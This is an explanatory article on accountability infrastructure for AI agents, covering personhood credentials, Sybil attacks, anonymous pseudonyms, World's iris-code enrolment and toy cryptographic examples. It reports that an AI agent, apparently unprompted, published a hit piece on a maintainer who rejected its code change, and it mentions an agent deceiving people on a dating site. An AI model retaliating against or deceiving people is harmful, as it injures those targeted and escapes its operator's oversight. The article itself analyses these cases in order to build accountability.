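# Proof of personhood, agent registries and proof of control: infrastructure for holding AI agents accountable

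## What accountability requires and the cryptography behind the proposals

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans a step towards a goal, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and repeats. People and companies use agents to write code, buy things, publish text and negotiate. When an agent causes harm, the injured party often cannot find out who was behind it. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several remedies. Personhood credentials show that an account belongs to a real and distinct person without naming that person. Agent registries are directories of agents and their keys. Tamper-evident logs make later changes to a record detectable. Delegation credentials are signed statements of what an agent may do. Remote attestation is a report, signed by a machine's hardware, of the software the machine is running. Proof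 of control is evidence that an agent stayed within its limits, in a form outsiders can check.

Anyone investigating a harm needs to know which agent acted, for whom, on what authority, what exactly it did, and who must now answer for it. A 2026 case shows how hard this can be to establish. An agent named MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, and a 1,100-word post attacking him appeared on the agent's blog. The person running the agent later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, this person had switched among models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The operator denied having ordered the post or read it in advance. Outsiders had no activity logs beyond the traces on GitHub,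 the site that hosts the code, so Shambaugh could only estimate what had happened. He gave 75% odds that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human pretending to be an AI was behind everything.

### Answering to someone

Several recent papers on AI take their idea of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) described it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a superior. The forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars had disputed whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens included them because the possibility of facing them, even if the forum never imposes any, distinguishes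 being held to account from volunteering information.

Rathbun's operator volunteered an explanation six days after the post. The operator had no obligation to explain, and no forum could summon them, so the explanation fails Bovens's test even if all of it was true.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework that applies Bovens to software built on language models, lists the standards for judging conduct as a separate element of the accountability relationship. These standards matter for agents because, if nobody recorded the limits on an agent's authority, a forum may learn exactly what the agent did and still have no settled basis for calling it a breach.

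Accountability requires more than transparency, which gives a forum information to work with but does not provide the forum or identify the actor. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* that one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". They propose what most people would call traceability, a reliable path from an action to an agent and from the agent to a definite legal person, and are helping to build it as a national system in China. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) similarly compare an agent's identifier to a licence plate, which means little on its own but lets others find the responsible party through a registry.

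He et al. argue that only this kind of accountability carries legal force. Under Bovens's definition, it looks more like a precondition for accountability, because the path leads only to a named party, who may refuse to explain anything or may be the wrong party. He et al. concede that a "straw principal" can be a definite legal person without being the one responsible.

Legal liability is also different from accountability. Courts are one of at least five kinds of forum in Bovens's scheme, and an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone can still be effective in obtaining redress. Conversely, a company can pay damages in a settlement without ever explaining what its agent did.

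Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same test to AI systems and concludes that in too many cases people cannot question them, argue with them or sanction them. For now, then, the actor to look for is a person or an organisation rather than the software itself.

### Agent, developer, operator, principal

There may be several parties to hold accountable for what an agent does. Suppose Ana's boiler fails, and she asks the assistant in a home-repair company's app to book a plumber for at most £150. The assistant books a visit at £400. The company runs the assistant on its own servers and under its own instructions, using a language model that an AI laboratory trained.

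The *agent* is the running assistant. The *developer* is the laboratory that made the model, the *operator* is the repairs company, and the *principal*, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, is Ana. Any of the last three could be at fault. The model may have lost track of the limit in a long conversation, the company's instructions may have favoured expensive partners, or Ana may have typed an extra zero. The plumber sees only a booking in Ana's name. Bovens calls this general difficulty the problem of many hands, meaning that outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct.

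Definitions can hide this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines the principal partly as the one to whom an agent's actions are "ultimately attributed". That is convenient for keeping records, but Ana would have good reason to object if the company's instructions had caused the overcharge. In the Rathbun case, the operator and the principal were apparently the same person, and there were several developers. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* calls it "attribution collapse" when nobody can tell whether an agent is impersonating a person, working for one, or substituting its own judgement for that person's.

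### Five cryptographic tools

The evidence needed to hold someone accountable has to exist before anyone asks for it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) notes that a party who may later have to give an account must decide in advance what information to preserve. In Ana's case that party is the repairs company, which would have a motive to alter the record in its own favour. Cryptography helps here because it lets other people check a record without trusting whoever kept it.

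**Hashes.** A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function always produces 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Anyone can rerun the calculation, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. So if the company sends Ana the hash of their conversation on Monday and produces a doctored transcript on Friday, the transcript's hash will not match the one she received. The hash doesn't show that the transcript was accurate on Monday. It also doesn't hide a text that is easy to guess, because someone who suspects that the text is a price can hash every price up to £1,000 and compare the results. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this. A Merkle tree extends hashing to a very large number of records, condensing them into one hash.

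A **digital signature** ties a message to a key. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. In a toy example of RSA, one of the older schemes, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash of the message is 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check it by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the hash of the message. If someone had altered the message so that its hash became 5, the check would fail.

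Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and derive the private key from them. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and they are secure only as long as factoring such numbers stays impractical. A fast factoring method would let forgers sign new records and backdated ones. Even while factoring is impractical, the check shows only that somebody used the private key, who could be the owner, a thief, or an agent with access to the owner's laptop.

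**Certificates.** A public key is only a number, so Ana needs a way to know whose it is. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers have chosen to trust, confirms that the repairs company controls its web address. It then signs a certificate, a short statement binding the company's key to that address until a certain date. Ana's browser checks the signature with a key that came with the software. Ana's security then depends on how carefully the authority checked and how quickly it withdraws the certificate if someone steals the company's key.

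**Credentials.** A credential is a signed statement of any fact an issuer will vouch for, not only a name. A trade body might sign a statement that the holder of a certain key is a registered gas engineer until June. To use the credential, the engineer presents it to a repairs company and signs a random number the company has just chosen. Someone who has copied the credential but not the private key cannot produce that signature. For an agent, the fact might be its operator's name or a spending limit. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points to a limit that has no close parallel for human tradespeople. The same model may respond differently to the same input, so even a sound credential about an agent's make-up does not guarantee its behaviour.

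Ordinary credentials also leak information, because the engineer shows the same key and signature every time, so two companies that compare their records can link the visits.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In DiResta's example, a student proves that she is a student without giving her name or her university. A small version of a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how this can work. The calculations below keep only the remainder after division by 23. Ana has a secret number, 7, and has published 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128. She wants to show that she knows the secret behind 13 without revealing it.

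1. Ana picks a random number, 4, keeps it to herself, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. Ana computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. In this arithmetic the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so she can subtract 22 and send 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both leave 8, and the proof passes.

A prover who does not know the secret can try to cheat by guessing the challenge and preparing a first message to suit it. They can prepare for only one challenge, because anyone able to answer two different challenges to the same first message could calculate the secret from the two answers. The chance of cheating successfully is therefore 1 in 11 in this example, and negligible at realistic sizes. The verifier learns nothing about the secret from the exchange, because anyone could fabricate a record of it by choosing the challenge and answer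 first and calculating the first message from them.

More elaborate proofs can establish statements such as "a university on this list signed a credential for a key that I hold", which is what the student needs. They are only as reliable as the university's enrolment check, and they do not stop her from lending the key to a friend.

### One party posing as many

None of these tools stops a single party from appearing under many names. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this problem and set out its basic theory. The paper considers peer-to-peer networks, in which a computer might store copies of a file with several strangers so that no single failure destroys it. If the strangers are all one machine, the copies offer no protection. Douceur therefore distinguished *entities*, the actual participants, from *identities*, the labels under which they appear. In a Sybil attack, one entity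 forges multiple identities. A hash of a public key makes a good identity in some respects, because it persists and nobody else can forge it, but anyone can generate another key in a moment.

One defence is to make each newcomer prove that it has its own resources, for instance by solving a computational puzzle. Douceur showed that this achieves little, because a machine with fifty times the resources of the weakest computer the system must admit can pass as fifty participants. If the tests do not all happen at the same time, an attacker can pass as any number of participants by solving the puzzles one after another.

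Letting existing members vouch for new ones works no better. Once attackers hold enough accepted identities to supply the required number of vouchers themselves, they can add as many more identities as they like. If honest members check newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can gain extra identities. With 1,000 honest members and a rule that ten must vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 identities.

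Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, except under conditions that no large system can meet. The authority may be easy to overlook, as when a network tells its members apart by internet address and so relies on the bodies that allocate addresses. As *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out, Douceur offered no method for the authority to ensure that each entity gets only one identity, and in practice authorities have relied on manual or in-person checks.

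Agents make all this worse because a language model can make a thousand accounts behave like a thousand people, which used to take human labour. Keys and accounts themselves were easy to create long before agents existed. Moltbook, a social network for agents, advertised 1.5 million of them, but the security firm Wiz found roughly 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to the Wiz researcher Gal Nagli, whom CTech quotes, a simple loop command was enough to create millions. Running 88 agents is not an abuse in itself, but it becomes a problem when a vote, a review score or a reputation system counts them as 88 independent participants.

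Rules that limit the influence of each identity do not work well either. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, gives newcomers very little weight, so the extra influence of a group of fake identities grows only in proportion to their number. But *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that a program can create an enormous number of identities. If a newcomer had a hundredth of an established member's weight, three hundred new agents would have as much weight as three established members and would cost almost nothing to create.

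*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that checks designed for people do not carry over directly to agents, because an agent has no body to scan and a copy can do everything the original can. Reid and colleagues suggest binding each agent to a verified principal, so that a reputation system can disregard multiple endorsements that trace back to one party. The system would then count people and organisations instead of agents, but somebody would still have to make sure that each person or organisation enrols only once.

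### Which mechanism is meant to answer which question

The table below shows roughly which proposals address which of the investigator's questions. The last question has no technical mechanism of its own, so laws, contracts and institutions have to settle it using whatever evidence the other mechanisms provide.

| Question | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Agent registry; remote attestation for the software it was running |
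| For whom? | Registry entry or delegation credential naming the principal; personhood credential where the principal need only be a real and distinct person |
| On what authority? | Delegation credential |
| What did it do? | Tamper-evident log |
| Did it stay within its limits? | Proof of control |
| Who must answer? | Law, contract and institutions |

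## Personhood credentials: proving one is a person without saying who

Suppose Ana wants to review the repairs company whose assistant booked the £400 plumber. The review site doesn't need her name, but it needs some assurance that a rival firm hasn't written fifty reviews like hers. People often call this checking for "a real person", which can mean checking any of five claims. These are that a human is behind the account, that they have no other account on the site, that they are present now, that they are the same person who used the account last month, and that they could be identified if a court needed a name. Evidence for one claim may be useless for another. If Ana's brother picks up her unlocked phone, a human is present, but not the same one as before.

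CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask visitors to read distorted letters or rotate a picture, only ever showed that a person was present. They never limited anyone to one account, because one person can solve a thousand of them. They are also no longer good evidence that a person is present. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that by 2010 a market was selling human puzzle-solving for as little as a dollar per thousand, and that a program can now pass every challenge in the common reCAPTCHAv2 with no more attempts than a person needs. Much of the inconvenience CAPTCHAs still cause falls on people who guard their privacy. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes the block pages and endless puzzles shown to anyone browsing in a private window or through a VPN.

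An identity check, such as a selfie with a driving licence, supports more of the claims, but the site then learns who Ana is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) also notes that AI tools can now fake both the selfie and the licence. It proposes a credential that supports the claims of existence, uniqueness and continuity without revealing identity.

| Claim | CAPTCHA | Identity check | Personhood credential |
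|---|---|---|---|
| A human exists behind the account | Barely, since programs pass | Yes, if the document is genuine | Yes, as of enrolment |
| The human has no other account here | No | Yes, if the site compares documents | Yes, for each issuer the site accepts |
| The human is present now | Barely, since programs pass | Only with a live check, which AI can fake | No, only that someone controls the holder's keys |
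| The human is the same one as before | No | Yes, if the site repeats the check | The same credential has returned, perhaps in other hands |
| Someone can identify the human | No | Yes | No, by design |

### The definition and the work since 2024

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential as a digital certificate showing that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. A system of these credentials must meet two requirements.

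An issuer of personhood credentials must give each person only one, so it has to check at enrolment whether the applicant already has a credential. It also has to make credentials expire, or periodically ask holders to prove themselves again, so that a stolen credential doesn't stay useful for long.

The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. The holder uses a different code at each service. The service learns that the holder has a valid credential and, if the holder agrees, that nobody has used this credential there before. Neither the issuer nor the services can link one person's codes to each other, even if they pool everything they know.

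The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography, as Adler and colleagues thought was the case in 2024. The cryptographic assumption is about particular schemes, so a system meant to last needs a way to replace them.

The name and the policy case come from this paper, whose 32 authors include DiResta, but the mathematics is older. *Cryptographic Pseudonyms*, by Bernstein, Longley and colleagues, traces it to a 1985 article by the cryptographer David Chaum, who wanted each person to have one pseudonym per organisation. *Pseudonym Systems* (2000), by Lysyanskaya and three co-authors, described a scheme that lets a user open accounts at many organisations under unlinkable pseudonyms, all tied to one master secret.

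Adler's group only sketched the cryptography. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, worked out a version for the European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app that will hold state-issued identity data. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, then defined the goal formally by describing an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that achieves it, and built protocols meant to be as safe as dealing with that party. Their framework also includes credentials that people issue to each other to record real-world relationships. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* presents a demonstration that uses both kinds of credential.

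Deployment is further behind. EU member states have until December 2026 to offer wallets, and the rules require wallets to generate a separate pseudonym for each service on request. But as Porcelli points out, the current design lets a user delete a pseudonym and create another, so a service cannot use pseudonyms to limit each person to one account.

In June 2026 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, announced a related protocol called PACT with the browser makers Mozilla, Google and Microsoft. A website that already has a relationship with a user issues anonymous tokens, which the user's browser presents to other websites (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). Porcelli objects that the relationship, such as an account or a phone number, costs an attacker no more than it costs an ordinary user. World, which enrols people by scanning their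 irises, had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and now counts about 18 million verified people.

### Enrolment and presentation, step by step

The design by Mayrhofer and colleagues shows how one credential can produce a different pseudonym for every service. Enrolment happens once.

1. Ana's wallet generates a long random number, the secret, and keeps it.
2. The wallet hashes the secret together with a second random number and sends the result to the issuer. This hash is a *commitment*, which ties Ana to the secret without revealing it.
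3. The issuer checks that Ana is a real person and has not enrolled before, for instance by looking at her passport and noting that someone has now used that passport number.
4. The issuer signs a credential that contains the commitment.

The issuer now holds Ana's commitment and knows that she has a credential, but it has never seen the secret. When Ana signs up at the review site, the wallet does the following.

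1. It reads the site's name from the certificate that secures the connection, so that another site can't ask for the pseudonym Ana uses here.
2. It computes the pseudonym as a hash of the secret and the site's name.
3. It sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof of three facts: Ana holds a valid credential from an accepted issuer, the credential contains a commitment to some secret, and the pseudonym comes from that same secret and this site's name.
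4. The site checks the proof and looks for the pseudonym in its list of accounts. If the pseudonym is already there, the site refuses to open another account.

The hash must include something secret. *zk-X509* (2026), a related scheme built on existing digital certificates, explains the risk of using the holder's public key instead. Banks and government portals routinely see that key, so any of them could compute the holder's pseudonyms and use them to track the holder.

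Mayrhofer and colleagues also describe a variant small enough to work by hand, in which the pseudonym is the hash of the site's name raised to the power of the secret. As in the earlier example of Schnorr's proof, the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Ana's secret is 7 and her commitment is 2⁷, which leaves 13. In this example, the review site's name hashes to 3, and the name of a tenants' forum where Ana complains about her landlord hashes to 8.

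- At the review site, Ana's pseudonym is 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2.
- At the tenants' forum, it is 8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves 12.
- Ben, whose secret is 8, appears at the review site as 3⁸ = 6,561, which leaves 6.

Ana still has to prove that she used the same secret, 7, in her pseudonym and her commitment. She picks a random number, 6, and sends the remainders of 2⁶ and 3⁶, which are 18 and 16. The site replies with the challenge 3. Ana computes 6 + 3 × 7 = 27, subtracts 22 as before, and sends 5. The site uses this answer in two checks. For the commitment, 2⁵ and 18 × 13³ both leave a remainder of 9. For the pseudonym, 3⁵ and 16 × 2³ both leave a remainder of 13. If Ana had used a different secret for the pseudonym, she could have passed both checks only by guessing the challenge in advance.

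If Ana tries to open a second account at the review site, her wallet gets 2 again and the site turns her away. If the site and the forum compare their lists, they see a 2 and a 12 but can't tell whether the numbers belong to one person or two.

The toy version leaves out some protection. The site sees Ana's commitment, 13, which would identify her on every site she used, so a real proof also hides the commitment and the issuer's signature. The toy secret is one of only eleven possibilities, so anyone can find it by trying them all. At realistic sizes, no known practical method can work back from the pseudonym to the secret on an ordinary computer. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that a future quantum computer could do it and link pseudonyms that people had used years earlier. Their keyed-hash version does not depend on the same mathematical problem.

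To allow each person three accounts, a site can have the wallet add a counter to the hash. The wallet proves that the counter is between 1 and 3 without revealing its value, so the three accounts stay unlinked. If the wallet adds the date instead, Ana gets a new pseudonym every day, and the site can recognise her only within that day.

All of this depends on the issuer accepting only one secret from each person. Someone with two secrets has two pseudonyms at every site. The rule is harder to apply when someone loses the phone that holds their secret. If Ana has a backup, she keeps her pseudonyms. If she doesn't, and the issuer lets her enrol again with a new secret, she loses all her accounts but also escapes every ban. Making re-enrolment easy for people who lose their secrets therefore also makes it easy for banned people to return under new pseudonyms.

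### Three things a holder can do

Ana might paste in a review that a chatbot wrote for her. Her credential would still be valid, because it certifies the account holder, not the text. Adler and colleagues consider this separation useful. They imagine a man who has lost his fluent speech and makes phone calls in an AI-generated voice. Companies that screen out synthetic voices keep cutting him off, and a personhood credential would let him show that he is a person. But readers will be wrong, perhaps often, if they take a "verified person" badge to mean that a person wrote the words.

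Ana might also let an agent run the account, and after sign-up the site has no cryptographic way to detect this. Porcelli accepts this by design, because a program then has only as many identities as the person behind it. In an example from Adler and colleagues, someone hands a dating profile to an agent that deceives potential partners. The limit means the agent can do this through one profile instead of hundreds, but it doesn't help the people whom that profile deceives. A dating site that bans agents has to look for other signs, such as an account that is active at all hours.

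Or Ana might collect credentials from three issuers that the review site accepts, say her government, her bank and a charity. Each issuer has kept to its rule of one credential per person, but each credential contains a different secret, so the site sees three unrelated pseudonyms and opens three accounts. According to Porcelli, the number of identities one person can have at a site is at most the sum of what each accepted issuer allows. With a thousand willing participants, a company could post three thousand reviews. Adler and colleagues reply that three accounts per person is far better than a hundred. That seems right for a review site, but the extra accounts could decide a close vote.

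### Stopping abuse without learning who did it

Unlinkability lets Ana criticise her landlord without the review site, the issuer or the landlord finding out who she is. It also protects someone who posts a lie about Ana. A service can respond with a ban or a rate limit, but a different kind of credential would be needed for a court to order disclosure of the person's identity.

A ban applies to the pseudonym. Someone who loses an ordinary account can open another with a new email address, but the holder of a banned credential gets the same pseudonym each time they try to rejoin the site. The ban does not carry over to other sites, where the holder has a different pseudonym. Sites that want to share bans can agree on a common name for the wallet to hash, as Bernstein and colleagues describe. This gives up some unlinkability, because every member of the group can then follow the holder across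 all of the group's sites. Lasting bans are also harsher on people who broke a rule by mistake, because they can no longer start again.

To enforce a ban, a site needs each visitor to have a lasting pseudonym, which some designs don't provide. Porcelli's near-term design gives each person a stock of anonymous single-use tokens, because today's wallets can't support anything better. A site can end an abusive session but can't recognise the same visitor returning with another token. The issuer could refuse to supply more tokens, but it never sees what happens at the site.

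Rate limits still work there, and they don't require a finding of wrongdoing. If an issuer allows twenty sessions a day and a site allows ten pages a minute for half an hour per session, one person and all their programs can fetch at most 6,000 pages a day from that site. Such limits are useful against scraping, spam and ticket-buying bots, but not against a single defamatory post.

The Rathbun case involved a single post. Had GitHub required personhood credentials, it could have permanently banned the operator, but Shambaugh still would not have known whom to sue or question. Adler and colleagues concede in a footnote that the legal theories holding people liable for their agents depend on someone being able to identify the principal, "which a PHC alone does not achieve".

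A court order could make the site hand over the pseudonym and the posts, and make the issuer hand over a list of everyone who had enrolled, but nobody holds a record connecting the two. Adler and colleagues intend this, because they treat a government that compels services to turn over records as a threat the system has to withstand. Investigators would have to fall back on network addresses, browser data and writing style, which the credential doesn't hide.

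Tracing a known person to their pseudonyms is much easier than tracing a pseudonym to a person. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains the secret can retroactively link its holder's pseudonyms, and they worry that powerful adversaries will force people to export it. Police who already suspect Ana and can get the secret from her phone could compute her pseudonym for any site. The design therefore protects an unknown wrongdoer better than a known dissident whose phone the police have seized.

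Designers can build disclosure in from the start. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, people who buy controlled chemicals use a different pseudonym with each vendor, so that vendors can't piece together a secret formula from a buyer's orders. Each buyer also gives a monitor the secret behind these pseudonyms, and vendors report every sale to the monitor, which can then see when several purchases come from one buyer. If the monitor also knows the buyer's name, a court can order it to disclose that name. But the monitor can link purchases without a court order, and so could a thief who copied its files.

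This is probably acceptable for explosives precursors but not for restaurant reviews. EU law already makes a similar distinction. Services may not refuse pseudonyms unless the law requires identification, as it does when someone opens a bank account, according to *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026). Agents that negotiate, publish and spend modest sums for people don't fit neatly into either category, because they can do serious harm in settings where nobody now has to show identification.

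### Exclusion and the power of issuers

If services start to require personhood credentials, people who can't get one will lose access. Adler and colleagues cite World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to get and keep a credential. Porcelli's design, which relies on EU wallets, excludes residents of other countries and anyone without a suitable phone. Making credentials optional only partly solves the problem, because readers may come to dismiss posts from unverified accounts.

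Issuers also gain power over people who do have credentials. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, or withdraw the identity documents needed to get them. In Porcelli's design, holders can then keep using existing tokens, but only until the current period ends. Short expiry dates protect against theft, but they give the issuer more chances to refuse renewal. An issuer may be able to choose which services can use its credentials, and it could secretly issue fraudulent ones to itself. Commercial issuers have their own interests. The Adler paper discloses that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, where several of the paper's authors worked, co-founded the company that developed World. The paper says it endorses no particular system.

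Their main answer to these worries is that several issuers should coexist. Someone who distrusts the government could enrol with a university or a community group, and someone rejected by one issuer could try another. This would help, provided that services accept more than one or two issuers and that the issuers are independent. Several issuers offer little more protection than one if a single government can pressure them all. A choice of issuers can also reduce privacy, because the proof normally reveals which issuer signed the credential. Porcelli notes that a credential from a national issuer reveals the holder's country, and one from a charity for refugees would reveal much more.

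The larger problem is that having several independent issuers weakens uniqueness. Under Douceur's result, uniqueness requires an authority that can tell when two identities belong to one participant, and nobody can do that across independent issuers. Each issuer that a service adds to include more people also lets everyone eligible for that issuer's credential open another account.

Adler and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this problem. A service can choose issuers whose eligibility rules don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Alternatively, issuers that rely on the same identity card can check with one another whether someone has already used it. The first option preserves uniqueness but leaves most people with only one issuer and no alternative if it turns them away. The second makes people depend again on one document and on the government that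 can revoke it. A forum or review site can probably tolerate a few accounts per person and accept many issuers, but a service that pays out money or counts votes per person cannot, so it will have to decide whom to exclude.

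## Checking that each person enrols only once

Service-specific pseudonyms limit Ana to one account per site only if the issuer never accepts two secrets from her. The issuer therefore has to recognise her if she returns with a new phone and perhaps a new name. It can do this by checking something she has only one of. Designers have tried a person's entry in state records, their place among people who know them, their presence in one place at a given moment, and their body.

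### Documents, acquaintances and meetings

Checking **state documents** is usually the cheapest method, because the state has already checked people's identities. The issuer assumes that each person has only one document and that a replacement can be recognised as one. Both assumptions sometimes fail. In many countries a renewed passport has a new number, so an issuer that stores only numbers would let Ana enrol again every ten years. If it stores names and birth dates instead, it will catch Ana but also turn away anyone who shares both with a person already enrolled. A dual citizen has two genuine passports. Criminals forge and steal documents, and a government can print them for people who don't exist. People without official identification can't enrol at all.

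**Vouching** relies on acquaintances to notice duplicates. Ana's friends can confirm that she is real, but they may not know whether her colleagues have already vouched for another account of hers. Attackers can also have their fake accounts vouch for each other, as Douceur showed. Some designs therefore examine the whole network of acquaintances. A thousand fake accounts may have many links to each other, but they connect to honest members only through people the attacker has fooled or paid. If the system admits at most five accounts through any one of these links and the attacker has twenty, he gets a hundred accounts instead of a thousand. The same limit can hurt recent migrants, isolated people and small communities because, like an attacker's accounts, they may have few links to the rest of the network.

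The computer scientists Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed **pseudonym parties** in 2008. In one version, people gather in halls in many towns on the same day. At noon the organisers close the doors, then hand each person one token on the way out. Nobody needs to give a name or show a document. Nobody can be in two halls at noon, so nobody can collect two tokens, and the organisers don't have to compare records afterwards.

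This may be the most private of the four methods, but it demands a lot from everyone. Enrolling 20 million people in halls of 500 would take 40,000 simultaneous meetings, and people would have to come back whenever their tokens expired. Carers, shift workers, and people who are ill or live far from a hall would often miss out. Organisers could cheat by handing out spare tokens or inventing a whole meeting, so each hall needs observers from elsewhere to count attendees. Idena, a blockchain network, moves the meeting online by setting its members puzzles at the same moment. This works only while programs can't solve the puzzles.

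**Biometrics** works only if bodies are distinct enough to tell everyone apart and nobody can fool the scanner. It leaves out people whose eyes or fingers the scanner can't read, people with no scanner nearby, and people who refuse. World, the iris-scanning project, compares the alternatives in its white paper (copy hosted by WorldDAO) and concludes that only biometrics meets all the requirements of a global system. World has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although the other methods do have problems at the scale of billions of people.

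### From an eye to an iris code

World, formerly Worldcoin, launched in July 2023 and issues a credential called World ID. It had enrolled over four million people when Spain halted its data collection in March 2024, according to Forkast's *Spain hits pause on Worldcoin’s data collection over privacy concerns*, and it now counts about 18 million. Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), gives one of the most detailed public accounts of how enrolment works. It handled the case for the whole EU because World's European subsidiary is in Bavaria.

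1. Ana, who must be at least 18, installs World's app. The app generates a private key and a public key, and the private key stays on her phone.
2. She shows a QR code from the app to the Orb, a scanner about the size of a football. The Orb's software checks that a living person is in front of it and that she isn't wearing a contact lens with a false iris pattern.
3. The Orb photographs her eyes and turns the images into iris codes, which are long strings of 0s and 1s.
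4. World's system compares her codes with those of everyone already enrolled. If it finds a match, it refuses her.
5. If it finds no match, it keeps her codes for future comparisons and adds her public key to a list on Ethereum, a public blockchain.

Ana's phone sends each website her pseudonym for that site and a zero-knowledge proof that the phone holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list. The website never sees anything about her eyes. However, BayLDA found that using the credential always sent the user's IP address to World.

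WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a chapter of the same white paper, describes how the iris code is made, using a modified version of a standard method by the computer scientist John Daugman. Mathematical filters measure the texture of small patches of the iris. For each patch, the software records the pattern's phase, which is roughly where the light and dark bands fall, and ignores its strength. It sorts the phase into one of four ranges. The labels of neighbouring ranges differ by only one bit, so a small measurement error changes at most one bit. In a demonstration, noise heavy enough to hide the texture completely changed fewer than 20% of the bits.

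Two scans of the same eye produce similar codes but rarely identical ones. Storing a hash of each code would be useless, because changing one bit gives a completely different hash. The system has to measure the distance between codes, which is the share of positions where they differ. Suppose Ana's code is 1011001110 and a later scan gives 1011011110. They differ in one position out of ten, so the distance is 0.1. Ben's code, 0010101011, differs from Ana's first one in five positions, so the distance is 0.5, about what two random codes would give. The system treats two codes as the same eye if their distance is below a threshold. Real codes are thousands of bits long, so strangers' codes very rarely come that close by chance.

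### Comparing codes that nobody can read

World can't discard the codes because the system needs them for comparison. Until May 2024 it kept them all in one database in readable form. A leak would have been permanent, since Ana can't replace her iris as she could a stolen password. World argued that a thief could not connect a code to a person without an Orb and its secret algorithm.

World then began splitting each code into random-looking shares and giving them to separate holders, who can compute a distance together without rebuilding the code. For example, suppose the stored code is 1011. As in the earlier examples, the arithmetic keeps only remainders, here after division by 16.

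1. The system picks four random numbers, 5, 12, 9 and 3, and gives them to the first holder.
2. It gives the second holder 12, 4, 8 and 14, chosen so that each pair adds up to the stored bit. The first pair, for instance, is 5 + 12 = 17, which leaves 1.
3. A newcomer arrives with the code 1001. Each holder adds its numbers where the newcomer has a 0 and subtracts them where the newcomer has a 1. The first holder gets 12 + 9 − 5 − 3 = 13. The second gets 4 + 8 − 12 − 14 = −14, which is the same as 2.
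4. They add 13, 2 and the number of 1s in the newcomer's code, which is also 2. The total is 17, which leaves 1.

The two codes do differ in exactly one position, and neither holder has seen the stored one.

Splitting the codes into shares protects them only while the holders keep the shares apart, because anyone with both shares can rebuild every code. In the first version, one holder was a German subsidiary of Tools for Humanity, the company that developed World, and the other was a German subsidiary of the Worldcoin Foundation, which ran it. Both used Amazon's cloud, and both still received each newcomer's code in full. World pointed to contracts that penalised the holders for merging the shares.

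Later versions are stronger. The security firm Least Authority audited one with three holders (*World*, 2024). In 2025 World introduced what it calls anonymized multi-party computation, which hides the distances and no longer requires anyone to submit a readable iris code (Crowdfund Insider, *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC*, 2025). Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, and university groups in Erlangen-Nuremberg, South Korea and Berkeley now hold the shares. Biometric Update reports that neither World's foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs any of the computers involved. World would therefore need its partners' help to rebuild the codes, which it did not need in 2023.

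The system can make up to 50 million comparisons a second, so checking a newcomer against 18 million people should take less than half a second if each person needs one comparison. Similar systems could be useful beyond World. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), the paper behind the method, mentions aid agencies, which need to stop people registering twice for scarce supplies.

Ana's phone holds her private key and, under a policy World calls personal custody, encrypted copies of her images and iris code. The Orb deletes its own copies after sending them. World says this gives Ana control of her data, but Spain's data protection agency, AEPD (2026), noted that she can apparently reach the data only through Tools for Humanity's app, so the company seems to keep some control over it.

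### How often strangers match

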